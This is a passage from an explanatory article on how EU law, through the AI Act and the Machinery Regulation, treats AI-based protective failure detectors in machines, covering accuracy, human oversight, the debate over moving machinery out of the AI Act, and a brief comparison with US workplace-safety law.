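Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. A system that meets them receives a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. This may not help much at first, because the legislators cite delays in producing those standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted in August that machinery standards covering AI were not yet available either, although the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

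One AI Act provision that still applies to machinery lets member states permit tests of high-risk systems in real workplaces, under a national framework. These tests could supply some of the factory data that failure-detector research lacks.

### What accuracy and human oversight would involve

The delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. As Launer and Karrasch summarise them, two of the requirements that matter most for a detector are that the system is accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, and that people can supervise it effectively. Nobody can know exactly how these requirements will apply to machinery until the Commission writes the acts, but some consequences are fairly clear.

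A single accuracy figure would be of little use to a buyer because failures are rare. A useful statement would include the miss rate (counting late alarms as misses), the false-alarm rate, and the tasks and conditions in which the maker measured them.

Keeping a detector accurate throughout its life is harder, because misses are rare and trigger no alert. If its miss rate doubles from 10% to 20% after a change of lighting, the expected number of misses in 1,000 cycles with 20 failures rises only from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 cycles it rises from 20 to 40, which is much stronger evidence. At one cycle a minute, 10,000 cycles take about a week of continuous running, and somebody has to inspect the finished parts to find the misses. A week could be far too long for a detector that protects people.

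The duty of human oversight is to supervise the detector itself, which takes more than answering its calls for help. An operator who answers a call can recognise a false alarm on arrival, but a missed failure triggers no call, and an operator who has come to rely on the alarms has little reason to look for one.

Effective oversight would therefore require checks beyond the alarm. The operator could inspect a random sample of cycles without an alarm, or stage a harmless failure at the start of each shift to test whether the detector responds. The detector could also show when its camera images no longer resemble those used for calibration. If any of these checks fails, the operator would need a way to switch to a safe fallback, because turning off a protective detector could leave people exposed to danger.

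The Machinery Regulation already requires the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions and allow people to correct the machine. For example, a protective detector that adjusted its own alarm threshold would need a fixed upper limit on that threshold, so that a long run of false alarms couldn't gradually raise it until the detector stopped giving alarms.

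### The case for and against the move

The legislators justified Regulation 2026/1744 mainly by arguing that two laws covering the same machine could overlap. They also cited the special nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules. As EUROGIP explains, a manufacturer shouldn't have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and sets the 2028 deadline to avoid a legal gap.

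The TÜV AI.Lab had argued against such a move in March 2026, during negotiations. It examined twelve areas of product law and found AI-specific requirements only in machinery law, where they covered just a few aspects of AI. It therefore argued that taking products out of the AI Act's direct reach would deregulate high-risk AI in practice. The lab predicted that replacement rules would not apply before the early 2030s, leaving a gap of five to ten years.

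The final law partly answers this objection. It moved only machinery, and it requires the Commission to act by a fixed date, the same date on which the AI Act's high-risk duties will start to apply to products that stayed in Section A. The move therefore causes no extra delay if the Commission acts on time. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's duties don't take effect for machinery in the meantime.

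The objection about fully trained systems is still unanswered. The delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI systems, and whether most detectors count as high-risk depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". If the narrow reading prevails, a detector that uses a frozen network to protect people could avoid both the compulsory assessment and the new duties on accuracy and oversight. It would still have to meet the general machinery requirements, but its maker could often be the only one to check that it did.

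### The United States

US federal law has no general requirement for such an assessment before sale. Workplace-safety law makes employers mainly responsible for protecting workers, and enforcement often follows an accident. After the robot killed Regina Elsea in Alabama, the US Department of Labor pursued the car-parts company that ran the plant and the staffing agencies that supplied workers. A US employer could install a protective detector without determining whether its network is self-evolving, but would still be responsible for its workers' safety if the detector missed a failure.
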